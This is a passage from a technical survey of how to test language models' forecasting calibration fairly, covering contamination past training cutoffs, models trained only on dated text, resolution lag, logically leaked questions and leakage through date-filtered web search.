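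Douven's results fit this explanation. He asked 15 models about Manifold questions with at least 75 traders each. Models whose training period covered some of these questions were right 5 to 26 percentage points more often on them than on later ones. On the 94 questions he counted as later than every cutoff, Claude Opus 4.6 fell from second place to ninth. Some of these comparisons are weak because the OpenAI models had only 27 questions inside their listed cutoffs. The disputed dates for Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 also make it uncertain which questions fall before or after those models' cutoffs. A direct test would give the same models Metaculus and Polymarket questions matched by amount of news coverage.

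### Looking for a step at the cutoff

A simple comparison of old and new questions can mislead even when a model has memorized no outcomes, because the model legitimately knows more about the world around its cutoff than about the world a year later. Zhang and Stadie tested five leading models on questions that resolved at least 30 days after each model's cutoff. Four did significantly better on the earlier half, by as much as 0.061 relative to the crowd's Brier score. If the documented cutoffs are right, memory of the outcomes cannot explain the difference.

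They also prove that a tester needs information beyond the scores to separate leakage from this honest advantage. If a model's average Brier score on old questions is 0.15, its score without leakage could be anything from 0.15 to 1, and collecting more questions doesn't narrow the range.

A model's general knowledge should become outdated gradually, while its memory of outcomes should stop at the cutoff, so a sudden worsening in its scores there suggests leakage. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* plotted quarterly scores for two models and found that they worsened abruptly at each model's own cutoff, by about 0.13 for GPT-5.1 and 0.17 for DeepSeek-V3.2. If harder questions were the cause, both models should have got worse at the same time.

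Zhang and Stadie looked for smaller jumps by comparing each model with others that had different cutoffs. None of four leading models showed a significant jump at its own cutoff. They also compared GPT-5.5 with two older OpenAI models, using live forecasts from the older models that ForecastBench had stored. Those forecasts could not contain leaked outcomes. The jump in this comparison was 0.078 at GPT-5.5's December 2025 cutoff (95% confidence interval 0.057 to 0.124). Only 60 of the questions fell before the cutoff, so the result is somewhat tentative.

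This method can easily miss leakage. In the comparison of four models, the smallest jump it could reliably detect was about 0.05 to 0.11. The jump is also less sharp when there is little training text about the final months, or when the news has nearly settled a question before it formally resolves. If the cutoff date is wrong, the method tests for a jump at the wrong time.

The wording of the questions can also hide a drop in accuracy at the cutoff. *Test of Time* (2025) compared questions about scientific papers from before and after models' cutoffs. Accuracy fell, as expected, on fill-in-the-blank questions, but not on questions that a language model had written from the same papers. The fall also disappeared when a model rephrased existing questions. These questions tested knowledge and coding, not forecasting, but many forecasting benchmarks also use questions written by language models,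 so steady accuracy across the cutoff does not show that such a benchmark is uncontaminated.

### Changing the date in the prompt

The method in *Fake Date Tests* needs no post-cutoff questions. One prompt sets today's date as 15 May 2005 and forbids the model to use knowledge from after May 2002. It gives the US central bank's interest rate (3.0%), economic growth (3.6%) and inflation (3.5%), and asks for the interest rate a year later. Kimi-K2, an open model, answered 5.0%, citing the central bank's behaviour in the 1990s. The rate did reach 5.0% in May 2006, but this answer alone cannot show whether the model reasoned well or remembered the rate.

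A second prompt contains the same figures and the same restriction but gives today's date as 15 February 2030. A model that ignored everything after May 2002, apart from the supplied figures, should forecast the same way with either date. The researchers drew 100 forecasts with each date, repeated this for 80 quarterly dates from 2005 to 2025, and compared the distributions. *Fake Date Tests* reports that none of the three models passed for interest rates, inflation or growth. The forecasts differed most around the financial crisis of 2007–2009 and the pandemic of 2020. For 2010–2012, forecasts with the real date put interest rates close to zero, where they in fact stayed, while forecasts with the false date were often higher.

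A model can fail this test without leaking. It may treat 2030 differently from other years, or it may misread the prompt and take the forecast date as the limit on its knowledge. The researchers checked the first possibility by varying the date within the future, where no model could know the outcome. The forecasts changed somewhat, but much less than between real and false dates. A model can also pass while leaking, if it draws on the same later knowledge under both dates. The test detects whether forecasts depend on the date but doesn't measure how much that dependence improves a Brier score, so it can't be used to correct a reliability curve.

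### Hiding names and dates

Another approach is to disguise the event so that the model cannot recall it. In *SocietyBench*, Wang, Bian and colleagues (2026) built forecasting questions from five real events, including the US dispute over TikTok and the Trump administration's tariffs. They replaced every name and moved all the dates in an event by the same random amount, up to 180 days, which preserved the intervals between them. Three language models then tried to identify the original event. If they found clues, the procedure changed more details and repeated the test. It rejected events that the models could still name.

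When Wang and colleagues restored the real names and dates, the models' average "calibration" score rose by only 1.0 point out of 100. This score measures the average distance between forecast and outcome, which is not calibration in the usual sense. They conclude that the models' judgements did not depend on memorised identities. The small change could also mean that the models recognised some of the events despite the disguise. The identification test makes this less likely but cannot exclude it, because a model may draw on a familiar pattern of events without being able to name the events.

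Masking works better when fewer clues remain visible, and a series of prices contains far fewer than a long political story. *From Knowing to Doing* (2026) disguised stock market data and asked ten models to identify the company and the date. Even with five guesses, the best model named the right company only 10.2% of the time, and no model got both company and date right in more than 1.5% of cases.

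Masking also removes knowledge that a forecaster should be allowed to use. *Anonymization and Information Loss* (2025) gives the example of a retailer close to bankruptcy, whose announcement means something different to a reader who knows the company's situation. A model that sees only "Firm 1" has to rely on what is typical of firms in general. Its probabilities may be well calibrated for anonymous firms but differ from those it would give for a named firm, which is the case most users care about.

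## Using models trained only on text before a known date

Training a new model from scratch, using only text from before a chosen date, is a more thorough solution than disguising events or telling a model to forget outcomes it may have seen. If the text is dated correctly, the model cannot have learned how any later event ended, so every event settled since then is a possible test question. With a cutoff at the end of 1999, a tester in late 2026 has almost 27 years to divide between the information gap and the forecast horizon, compared with ten months for a January 2026 cutoff.

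A series of such models, one per year, also reduces the uncertainty that comes from relying on a single test period. In the earlier coin example, spreading the 1,000 flips over 26 games instead of one would cut the standard deviation from 16.7 to 3.6 percentage points. Real years are not fully independent, so the gain would be smaller.

He, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models*, built the ChronoGPT series by training a model on text from before 2000, then continuing to train it on newer text and saving a version for each year. Kelly, Schwab and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models*, used the same method with a larger model, PIT-4B. *DATEDGPT* (Yan, Tang and colleagues, 2026) instead trained each of its twelve models from scratch. TypewriterLM (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026, *A Language Model from 1913*) and talkie (Levine,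 Duvenaud and Radford, 2026, *Introducing talkie*) have much earlier cutoffs.

| Model | Parameters | Cutoffs | Training text |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChronoGPT | 1.5 billion | Yearly, 1999–2024 | 7 billion tokens from before 2000, then 65 billion more up to 2024 |
| PIT-4B | 4 billion | Yearly, 2013–2024 | 1 trillion tokens in date order |
| DatedGPT | 1.3 billion | Yearly, 2013–2024 | About 100 billion tokens per model |
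| TypewriterLM | 7.24 billion | 1913 | 54 billion tokens |
| talkie | 13 billion | 1930 | 260 billion tokens |

### Dating the documents

DatedGPT's training text comes from Common Crawl, a project that archives the web. Yan and colleagues sorted the pages by the year in which Common Crawl collected them. A page collected in 2015 may date from the 1990s, but it cannot contain news from 2016. The collection date is therefore a safe upper limit, although a model's knowledge may lag well behind its nominal cutoff, which makes the true information gap longer than it looks. Kelly and colleagues describe the dates in FineWeb, the larger collection from which DatedGPT's pages come, as publication dates. Yan and colleagues treat them as collection dates, and so do Su, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *What Improves During Pretraining?*

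Printed sources can have the opposite error, a recorded date earlier than the text itself. Luo and colleagues filtered library volumes by each item's main catalogue date, which for a journal can be the year the series began, so a journal founded before 1913 could bring in volumes from decades later. They traced two of TypewriterLM's leaked answers, about the foundation of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, to such volumes. Old books can also carry modern introductions and footnotes. Levine and colleagues found that talkie contained information about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency, which began in 1933, and some details of the postwar division of Germany. They also warn that the most accurate software for transcribing scanned pages sometimes inserts modern facts.

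### Keeping the instruction data old

Base models are usually tuned on examples with answers written by present-day people or language models. Yan and colleagues instead made a new set of examples for each year by having a language model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, turn documents from that year into questions and answers. It was allowed to use only words from the document and a fixed list of function words, such as conjunctions and pronouns. A script discarded every pair that broke this rule, which left about 60,000 pairs per year. Luo and colleagues applied a similar rule to TypewriterLM's answers. The rule keeps out new names and terms, but a modern model could in principle still use old words to state a fact from after the cutoff.

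He, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models*, filtered existing examples instead. They used GPT-4.1 to check whether each example contained anything that emerged or became important after 1999, and kept only those it classified as free of such content with maximum confidence. They then tuned every version of ChronoGPT-Instruct, from 1999 to 2024, on the same remaining set of more than 425,000 examples. This avoids giving any version information from after its cutoff, but He and colleagues suspect that it pulled the later versions back towards the language of the 1990s.

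Talkie's tuning was less strict. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated its answers during training, and Levine and colleagues concede that this shaped its behaviour in anachronistic ways. An earlier version wrote in listicles after this tuning.

### Checking the boundary with perplexity

Builders check a cutoff by measuring how improbable the model finds text about each year. The standard measure is *perplexity*. For a text of *n* tokens,

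perplexity = exp(−(1/*n*) × ln P(*w*₁ … *w*ₙ))

A perplexity of 20 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. Models that split text into tokens differently are easier to compare in *bits per byte*, which is the negative base-2 logarithm of the text's probability, divided by the text's length in bytes. Both measures should rise for text about events after the cutoff.

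Yan and colleagues ran this check on company news headlines from each quarter between 2013 and 2024. The 2020 model's relative perplexity fell until around its cutoff and then rose steadily, and the other models showed the same pattern at their own cutoffs. Luo and colleagues used 2,344 events from Wikipedia's timelines of 1700 to 2025. TypewriterLM and other historical models had higher surprisal on events after their cutoffs, while Llama-3.1-8B, a modern model, showed no such rise. Talkie's surprisal on events from *The New York Times* rose after 1930, especially for the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off.

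A rising average can hide individual leaks, so Luo and colleagues also asked the models to explain events and give their years. The better of TypewriterLM's two tuned versions gave a correct explanation and year for 6.2% of events before its cutoff and 0.1% of those after it, or about one event in 1,168. The second figure is weaker evidence against leaks than it seems, because a model that cannot recall most of the events it has read about would probably not recall most leaked ones either. Talkie is a stricter test of the method. By the same standard, it recalled 34.5% of earlier events and none of the later ones, even though it knew about Roosevelt.

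He et al. asked ChronoGPT-Instruct to complete lists of US presidents and sentences about major events. No version gave the right answer for an election or event after its cutoff. But the researchers recorded only the most probable continuation. A post-cutoff document in the training data could raise the probability of the right answer from 5% to 30%, enough to distort a Brier score, without making it the top choice.

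A tester who compares the probabilities that different yearly models give to the same event should use changes in the probabilities of timeless statements as a control. Su and colleagues measured how much the likelihood of fixed questions and answers varied across eight yearly versions of PIT-4B. One of the more variable items was the statement that a meteoroid becomes a meteorite when it hits the surface of a planet, which has nothing to do with the year.

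### How much did seeing the future help?

Researchers can use models with yearly training cutoffs to measure directly how much later knowledge helps. Yan and colleagues took 61,290 sets of company headlines from 2014 to 2024 and asked the models whether each was good, bad or neutral for the share price. In the clean version, each year's model judged the following year's headlines. In the contaminated version, the 2024 model judged them all. A judgement one standard deviation more favourable was associated with a next-day return 28.3 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) higher in the clean version and 33.0 higher in the contaminated one.

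Their best-known figure, a "lookahead premium" of 26.4 basis points, is not the difference between those two numbers. It comes from a regression of the next-day return *r* on the clean judgement *s*<sub>clean</sub> and its difference from the contaminated judgement *s*<sub>late</sub>:

*r* = β₁*s*<sub>clean</sub> + β₂(*s*<sub>late</sub> − *s*<sub>clean</sub>) + other terms

A one-standard-deviation increase in the difference was associated with 26.4 basis points of additional return, a highly significant result. However, β₂ measures how much weight the later model's judgement deserves once the clean model's is known. If two models made independent errors about the same headline, both would deserve some weight, even if neither had been trained on text published after it. Part of the premium may therefore come from combining two judgements. Running the regression with an older model in place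 of the 2024 one would show how large that part is.

A study by He and colleagues reached a milder conclusion with a similar task. It compared trading strategies by their Sharpe ratio, the average return divided by its variability. ChronoGPT-Instruct, using only versions from before each prediction year, scored 0.95, while Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, an ordinary model, scored 1.76. They infer that at least 54% of the apparent predictability remains without leakage, since Llama is also larger and trained on far more text. This is weak evidence about leakage, because the smaller Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, also an ordinary model, scored only 0.38, which shows that differences in ability can outweigh any advantage from later knowledge. Their comparison of ChronoGPT versions is more informative. If knowledge of the future helped a great deal, the latest version should have been the best throughout, but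 it was not. Yan and colleagues found no significant premium for ChronoGPT either, although a model this weak may be unable to exploit what it has seen.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Does Training on Future Data Pay?*, found that later training data usually worsened forecasts of stock market returns one to twelve months ahead. They used models that take series of numbers as input, not language models. The models' developers had trained a separate version, or *vintage*, on share returns up to the end of each year. For a forecast starting in 2010, Chen and colleagues replaced the clean vintage, whose training data ends in 2009, with the vintages ending in 2010, 2011 and 2012, and left the input unchanged.

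Among vintages trained on US returns, the later ones had larger squared errors for the US market in 18 of 20 combinations of model and horizon. The median increase in error was 5.94% of the error from always predicting the historical average. The study also includes the kind of control that the headline regression needs. Moving from a vintage one year too old to the clean one reduced the error by 0.72 percentage points on the same scale, whereas moving one year past the forecast date increased it by 5.65. But when the vintages were also trained on share returns outside the US, the later ones were slightly better, with a median gain of 1.37 points.

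The arithmetic of squared error explains how extra information can hurt. If *e* is the outcome minus the clean forecast, and *D* is the change that a later vintage makes to the forecast, the new squared error is

(*e* − *D*)² = *e*² − 2*eD* + *D*²

The change helps only if 2*eD* is larger than *D*² on average. The same is true of the Brier score. Suppose an event's true probability and the clean forecast are both 40%. A later model that moves the forecast to 60%, for reasons unrelated to the outcome, adds 0.2² = 0.04 to the expected score.

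Leakage can still bias tests on events, despite this result. A model of returns learns general patterns from its data, and patterns from 2012 may not fit 2010 well. But a language model's data can include a sentence that states who won an election, and documents of that kind improved the Brier scores in Zhang and Stadie's experiment.

### Nobody has yet plotted the curve

None of this work measures calibration on later events. The papers on DatedGPT and ChronoGPT-Instruct and the main text of the TypewriterLM paper contain no reliability curve for events. Chen and colleagues forecast returns, so they have no event probabilities to plot. Levine and colleagues were still developing their forecasting tests when they released talkie. *Chronologic* (2026) calculates Brier scores from talkie's likelihoods, and talkie's base model came first in every category. But the questions test how well a model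 represents the past rather than how well it predicts later events.

The surprise measurements cannot be used to draw a reliability curve, because lists of historical events contain only things that happened. A reliability curve also needs events that could have happened but didn't.

Even a good calibration curve from these models might not apply to larger ones, and commercial models are also tuned far more extensively. A dated model may give poor probabilities simply because it misinterprets the question. DatedGPT's tuned 2024 model scored 23.7% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge on which guessing gets 25%. The 2010 version of ChronoGPT-Instruct filled in Bill Gates as the winner of the 2020 presidential election. Kelly and colleagues argue that avoiding leakage sacrifices "very little" performance, but PIT-4B averaged 58.1% on seven reasoning tests, compared with 69.2%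 for Gemma-3-4B, an ordinary model of similar size. For now, dated models are better suited to comparisons within one family, such as testing whether uncertainty grows with the years since the cutoff.

More training would help, but an early cutoff limits the supply of text. ChronoGPT had been trained on about 70 billion tokens by 2024, while Qwen-1.5-1.8B-Chat, an ordinary model of similar size, had been trained on 2.2 trillion. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens from before 1931, enough to train a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT.

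## Writing questions and waiting for their answers

Forecasting questions include events that never happened, unlike lists of historical events. Testers take these questions from forecasting platforms and prediction markets, generate them from news articles, or fill in templates with entries from a data series. The choice affects which subjects the test covers, how often the answer is yes, and which errors enter the calibration curve.

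### Markets, news and templates

Prediction markets offer by far the most questions. *Whether Is Not When* (Fan, Sun and Zhao, 2026) collected 2.37 million Polymarket markets up to September 2026. Of the yes-or-no markets that had settled, 74% resolved no. One reason is that a single contest often produces several questions, as the Real Madrid match did with its three possible results. Metaculus is much smaller. *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events* (Lehmann, 2025) found 2,018 settled yes-or-no events there in August 2024. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 30% of answers on Metaculus are yes, and that the site has had to annul about 8% of its questions even though people write and review them carefully.

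News articles give a tester more control over subjects and dates. For *Are LLMs Prescient?*, Dai, Teehan and Ren (2025) had language models write 31,510 questions from articles published between 2020 and 2024, about 17 a day. Just over half were yes-or-no questions. The model had to write one question with the answer yes and one with the answer no for each article, so the share of yes answers reflects the instructions rather than how often such events happen.

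ForecastBench's original bank held 4,375 questions made from templates, which are fixed sentences with blanks. One template produces questions about whether a country will have more protests, or another type of conflict event, in the 30 days before a date than its monthly average over the previous year. Others produce questions about whether the temperature at a French weather station will be higher than today, or whether a share will close higher.

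The proportion of yes answers depends on the template. Over a week, a stock price is about as likely to rise as to fall, while a swimming record will almost certainly stand. Forecasts on such questions tend to cluster near 0%, 50% and 100%, which leaves little data for the rest of the reliability curve. Template questions can also have practical flaws. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* notes that some ForecastBench questions ask whether a figure will exceed today's value without giving that value. Karger and colleagues resolve template questions with the latest available data, so a later revision can change an answer.

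Most of the sources in ForecastBench's question bank are narrow, as shown in a table that Paleka and colleagues reproduce. The figures below come from that table and omit the 19 questions from the RAND Forecasting Initiative.

| Source | Type | Questions | Largest subject | Share of source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polymarket | Market | 914 | Sports | 51% |
| Metaculus | Market | 722 | Science and technology | 24% |
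| Manifold | Market | 372 | "Other" | 41% |
| ACLED | Template | 3,220 | Security and defence | 100% |
| Yahoo Finance | Template | 509 | Economics and business | 100% |
| Wikipedia | Template | 428 | Health and biology | 50% |
| FRED | Template | 166 | Economics and business | 100% |
| DBnomics | Template | 52 | Environment and energy | 100% |

ACLED supplies half the bank, so a random sample of the bank would mostly test forecasts of conflict counts. Karger and colleagues designed ForecastBench's rounds to draw equally from each source, which makes them less lopsided but doesn't add subjects that a source lacks. Of the bank's 297 health questions, 215 come from Wikipedia, whose only health template is for questions about whether a vaccine for some disease will exist by a given date. Good calibration on those questions is little evidence of good calibration on hospital admissions or drug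 approvals.

Discarding surplus no questions to even out the yes and no answers invalidates a calibration test, because it makes a calibrated forecaster's probabilities look too low. Suppose 30% of the answers are yes and the forecaster is perfectly calibrated. To reach an even split, the tester discards four out of every seven no questions at random. Of 100 events given a 20% chance, the 20 that happened all remain, but only about 34 of the 80 that didn't happen are left, so the observed frequency rises to 37%. For events given a 60% chance, it rises to 78%.

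### When a settled question gives away its answer

The date of a retrospective test can reveal the answer to a question, a problem Paleka and colleagues call *logical leakage*. In their example, a tester in 2025 uses the question "Will Queen Elizabeth live to be 100 years old?" with 2021 as the forecast date. She died in 2022 and would have turned 100 in 2026. A model with access to the test date can infer that if the question has an answer, it is no, because nobody could have confirmed a yes before 2026.

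Questions about whether something will happen before a deadline can leak a yes answer, because only a yes can settle them early. Halawi and colleagues (2024) built the dataset for *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* from questions that resolved between June 2023 and January 2024. One was "Will Sudan experience a civil war before 2036?" It could not have resolved no until 2036, so its presence in the dataset implied a yes. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the dataset's questions had resolved early in this way. In *PROPHET*, a dataset by Tao and colleagues (2025), at least 10% of questions were trivial for the same reason.

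Ordinary quality filters don't remove these questions. *Introducing FORECAST* (Yuan, Ding and Vlachos, 2025) kept only Metaculus questions with a definite resolution and at least 100 forecasts, and excluded ambiguous ones. Yet its example of a yes-or-no question is whether a leading AI lab will be established in China by 2026, which the 2025 paper marks as yes. The wording may be clear and the answer correct, but the question could not have resolved to no before its deadline.

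If a model with an average Brier score of 0.20 answered 3.8% of the questions perfectly by deduction, its score would improve to about 0.192. That gain is four times the lead in the early comparison with Metaculus forecasters. Paleka and colleagues acknowledge that they have no proof that models exploited these flaws, but the same questions distort a reliability curve even if the model deduces nothing.

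### Waiting for the deadline

Suppose that on 1 January a model answers 100 questions about whether different events will happen within the year. Each event has a 30% chance of happening, spread evenly over the year, and the model gives each one 30%. By the end of June, about 15 events have happened, and their questions have resolved yes. No questions have resolved no, because the other events could still happen in the remaining six months.

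| When and how the tester scores | Questions counted | Resolved yes | Observed frequency | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of June, resolved questions only | 15 | 15 | 100% | 0.49 |
| End of June, open questions counted as no | 100 | 15 | 15% | 0.15 |
| After 31 December, all questions | 100 | 30 | 30% | 0.21 |

The last row shows that the model is perfectly calibrated. Scoring only the resolved questions in June would make it look badly underconfident, since events it gave a 30% probability would appear to happen every time. Counting the open questions as no is also wrong. It halves the observed frequency, so the model's probabilities look too high, and it makes the Brier score better than it should be.

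This is *resolution lag*. Lehmann simulated it with 100,000 random events and a forecaster who knew each event's exact probability. The forecaster's curve ran above the diagonal at every date until the last deadline had passed. Lehmann then measured the effect in 435,259 Metaculus forecasts on the 2,018 settled events. Only 35 of the events, or 1.7%, had a deadline after the data were collected. One was whether the Taliban would capture the presidential palace in Kabul by September 2026, which they did in 2021. Including those 35 events raised the observed frequency, for given forecasts, by 1.47 percentage points, a large shift for so few events. The shift could be much larger in a newer dataset with more open questions. Metaculus corrects for the problem in its public track record.

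The remedy is to score whole *cohorts*. A cohort contains every question with the same forecast date and deadline, and the tester scores it only after the deadline has passed and all the answers are in. In a retrospective test, the tester therefore selects questions by deadline instead of by resolution date. Scoring whole cohorts also removes logical leakage, since both answers are possible for every question in the cohort. Paleka and colleagues recommend the same condition, that a tester should be able to verify every possible resolution at the time of the evaluation.

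The drawback of this rule is that it discards long-range questions that already have answers. ForecastBench avoided this problem while it gave open questions provisional scores, but it appears to have switched to scoring only resolved market questions, which brings back resolution lag.

A better way to get early results is to ask at the start for probabilities by several deadlines. If the model had also given each event a 15% chance of happening by 30 June, the tester could have scored those forecasts in July and found them well calibrated. Lehmann makes this point about the US Geological Survey's 2008 earthquake forecasts for California, which gave only the probability over 30 years. Nobody can score them fairly until 2038, but yearly probabilities would have allowed a check at any time.

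### Questions written after the event

Retrospective testers can make up for the shortage of settled questions by generating new ones from news about past events. But the question writer, whether a person or a language model, then knows the outcome. Paleka and colleagues cite a question from the dataset by Dai and colleagues about whether someone will find a body in a trash can on one particular block of Omira Street in Detroit in early November 2024. Hardly anyone would have had a reason to ask this in October. A sensible forecaster who didn't know the outcome would put the chance at practically zero, but the answer is yes, because the question was based on a report that someone had found a body there.

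A model that is well calibrated about the world will look badly underconfident on such questions. It can do better by learning that oddly specific questions tend to resolve yes. Paleka and colleagues estimate that nobody would have asked over 90% of the dataset's questions beforehand, though they call this judgement subjective.

To test how well a model could do using shortcuts alone, they also trained DeBERTa, a small language model released in 2021, on the earlier questions and tested it on later ones without giving it any news. It could not have known the outcomes and was probably too weak to reason about them. The main text reports accuracies of over 80% on yes-or-no questions, where guessing would get 50%, but the appendix reports up to 80% on questions with four options, where guessing would get 25%. Either figure means that the wording of the questions reveals a lot about their answers.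 The same method reached only 55% on Metaculus questions and 59% on Manifold questions.

Dai and colleagues filtered their questions with a language model, which scored each one on seven criteria, including whether the wording leaked information. A question needed 13 of 14 points to pass. The model's decisions matched the consensus of four human annotators on 85% of a sample of 60 questions. But no criterion covered whether anyone could have thought of the question in advance, and some weak questions passed. One was whether the key prosecution witness in Donald Trump's New York trial would be someone other than Michael Cohen, which makes it easy to guess that the witness was Cohen. Another was how many US states the total solar eclipse of April 2024 would cross, which astronomers had worked out long before.

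Stricter filtering helps but removes most of the material. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* describes a set of training questions with short written answers, such as a name. A language model generated about 745,000 candidate questions from 248,000 articles. A second model rejected 60% of them, usually because the article did not clearly establish the answer. Over 40% of the questions it then selected contained the answer word for word, despite instructions to avoid this. About 52,000 remained after rewriting and further filtering. Searching for the answer's exact words would not catch the Detroit question, because its answer is "yes".

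News articles can also report events late, so an article from July may describe something that happened in April, before a model's cutoff. For their test set, the researchers had a model with web search look for the earliest date each answer was known, then reviewed the remaining questions by hand. Of the 1,000 initial questions, 302 passed all the checks.

Filtering cannot add questions that the news never prompted. If a company closes in early 2025, reporters soon stop writing about it, so a question generator working from later articles is unlikely to produce a question about its third-quarter revenue. A forecaster in 2024 could reasonably have faced that question, and the answer would have been zero.

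Bosse and colleagues avoided hindsight by generating their questions before the events happened. In late September and early October 2025, language models with web access read news articles and company forecasts, proposed topics and turned them into precise questions with deadlines up to 31 December. Other models checked each question for quality, ambiguity and whether software could resolve it. Of 14,073 questions, 1,499 remained, and 29.1% of those resolved yes, close to the share on Metaculus. Expert forecasters accepted about three quarters of a sample, called 17% trivial and rejected 8% as flawed. One weakness was that many questions were about whether an institution would carry out an announced plan within three months, and the answer to these was almost always no.

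This method lacks the main advantage of a retrospective test, since the researchers had to wait until January for the answers. But testers can reuse the questions to retrospectively test any later model whose cutoff falls before the forecast date, provided they also save what forecasters could read at the time.

### Wrong and disputed answers

Polymarket settles most of its questions through an outside system called UMA, in which someone proposes an outcome and puts down a deposit. If nobody objects within a set period, between two hours and two days, the outcome stands. Otherwise the dispute can go to a vote among holders of UMA's digital tokens. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) reports that about 1.5% of proposals are disputed. Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?*, found 558 disputed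 events among 140,582 on Polymarket, or 0.4%. Neither figure is an error rate, because an undisputed outcome can still be wrong.

The best-known dispute was over whether the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, would wear a suit in public before July 2025. He went to a NATO summit in a dark jacket, shirt and trousers. Traders disagreed about whether this was a suit, and the voters settled on no, after more than $200 million in trading. Wen and colleagues argue that disputes come mainly from events and conflicting reports, not from badly written rules, though the suit dispute was about the meaning of a word. They base this on the finding that language models could not predict disputes from the rules alone. The best model was right 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This is weak evidence, because the models may have been poor at spotting ambiguities.

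Automated resolution also makes mistakes. Paleka and colleagues cite an error rate of 1% to 5% from *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024), which used a language model with web search to check the answers to news-generated questions. About half of the discrepancies came from contradictory information online that left even the researchers unsure. The researchers also discarded 2,095 of 4,763 questions because the model could not resolve them or disagreed with the source article, so the remaining questions are probably easier to resolve than most.

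Bosse and colleagues used three copies of a Gemini 3 Pro agent to answer their questions, with Claude Opus 4.5 as a tiebreaker, and had an expert check 100 of the answers. Four were wrong. One "yes" should have been "no", one "no" should have been "yes", and two questions should have had no answer. From this sample they estimate an error rate of 4.9%, with a 95% interval of 1.6% to 9.8%.

The hardest thing to verify is that an obscure event did not happen. A US attack on Greenland would be widely reported, so a lack of news is good evidence that there wasn't one. A lack of news proves little about whether the US Treasury added at least five Venezuela-related names to its sanctions list under particular orders, which was one of the questions. Answering it requires searching the Treasury's database, and the Gemini agents got it wrong. A resolver that treats a lack of news as a no will miss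 some real events, which lowers the observed frequencies and makes a forecaster's probabilities look too high.

Random errors have a different effect. If a share *e* of all answers is flipped by mistake, a true frequency *f* appears as

*e* + (1 − 2*e*)*f*

With an error rate *e* of 5%, events that happen 2% of the time appear to happen 6.8% of the time, and events that happen 98% of the time appear to happen 93.2% of the time. A perfectly calibrated forecaster therefore looks overconfident at both ends of the curve, where the log score also penalizes wrong answers most heavily, though nothing changes at 50%. A gap of a few percentage points at either end is weak evidence of miscalibration unless the tester knows the error rate.

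### One event, many questions

Polymarket listed 63 markets on whether the US would strike Iran, each with a different deadline in 2026. Twenty-five of these markets were still open a week before the strike on 28 February. The seven with deadlines before the strike resolved no, and the other 18 resolved yes. Counting them separately in a reliability curve would treat one military decision as 25 pieces of evidence.

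Fan and colleagues found such series by removing the date from each question and grouping the questions that then matched. This reduced 1,551 markets on geopolitical conflicts to 338 series. They also grouped series about the same conflict into 45 "storylines" and calculated their margins of error by resampling whole storylines. Template questions need similar treatment. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* counts only 355 distinct questions among 400 combinations of question and date from ForecastBench.

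Duplicate questions are harder to find when their wording differs. Bosse and colleagues converted each question into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, clustered similar questions and had a language model remove true duplicates from each cluster. Their final set contains 121 questions on diplomacy over the war in Gaza. Even if none are duplicates, a single ceasefire could determine the answers to many of them, so they belong in one group when the tester calculates margins of error.

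### A checklist for a question set

- Include a question only if its deadline has passed by the scoring date and someone could have confirmed either answer by then. Select questions by deadline, never by the date they resolved.
- Fix the wording, the deadline and the source of the answer before the forecast date. Define any word that people could argue about, and decide in advance which release of a data series counts and what happens if the source stops publishing.
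- If a question compares a future figure with today's, give the model today's figure.
- Group near-duplicates and questions that one event could settle. Give each group a limited weight, and resample whole groups to calculate margins of error.
- Report the share of yes answers, leave it as it is, and show separate results for markets, news questions and templates.
- Train a small, old model on the wording alone. If it predicts the outcomes of later questions well, rewrite or discard the questions.
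- Check a random sample of answers by hand, including the noes. Bosse and colleagues needed 13 minutes per question on average, so 100 questions take about 22 hours.

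## Controlling what the model can read when it forecasts

The tester has to decide what the model may read before it answers the questions, and this choice can greatly affect its score. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) tested a forecasting system on live prediction markets in August 2025, with and without web search. On the 64 markets that closed by 26 August, the system scored 0.100 with search and 0.361 without, where answering 50% every time would have scored 0.25. The outcomes did not exist yet when the system searched, but in a retrospective test the same tool would search a web that already contains the answers.

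### How a date-filtered search leaks

The usual precaution is to limit a search engine to pages from before the forecast date, for example by adding "before:2021-11-11" to a Google query. Later information can still enter when the engine compares that date with the date it has recorded for each page, when it ranks the pages that pass and returns links to them, and when the forecasting system reads the pages as they are today.

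A page may have changed since its recorded date. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (El Lahib, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a question, with a forecast date in November 2021, about whether North Korea would launch another intercontinental missile before 2024. The search returned a missile database that first appeared in 2017, to which its publisher had kept adding launches through 2023. Live data causes the same problem. When Alur and colleagues asked a search service about Tapestry's shares as of July 2024, the answer included the price from July 2025, taken from a constantly updated box on a financial website.

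Sometimes the article is unchanged but other parts of the page have been updated. For the missile question, the search also returned a 2016 article with a list of related stories, one of which mentioned a launch in December 2023. Comments and advertisements can also reveal later events. The page's date can also be wrong. One page gave its last update as 2020 but stated that Finland had joined NATO in 2023, so checking the date would not have caught the leak.

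A search result can reveal an answer even by what it omits. For example, a search on whether the US and Iran would be at war by 2024 returned a CNN timeline of the conflict that ran to 2025 and listed no war.

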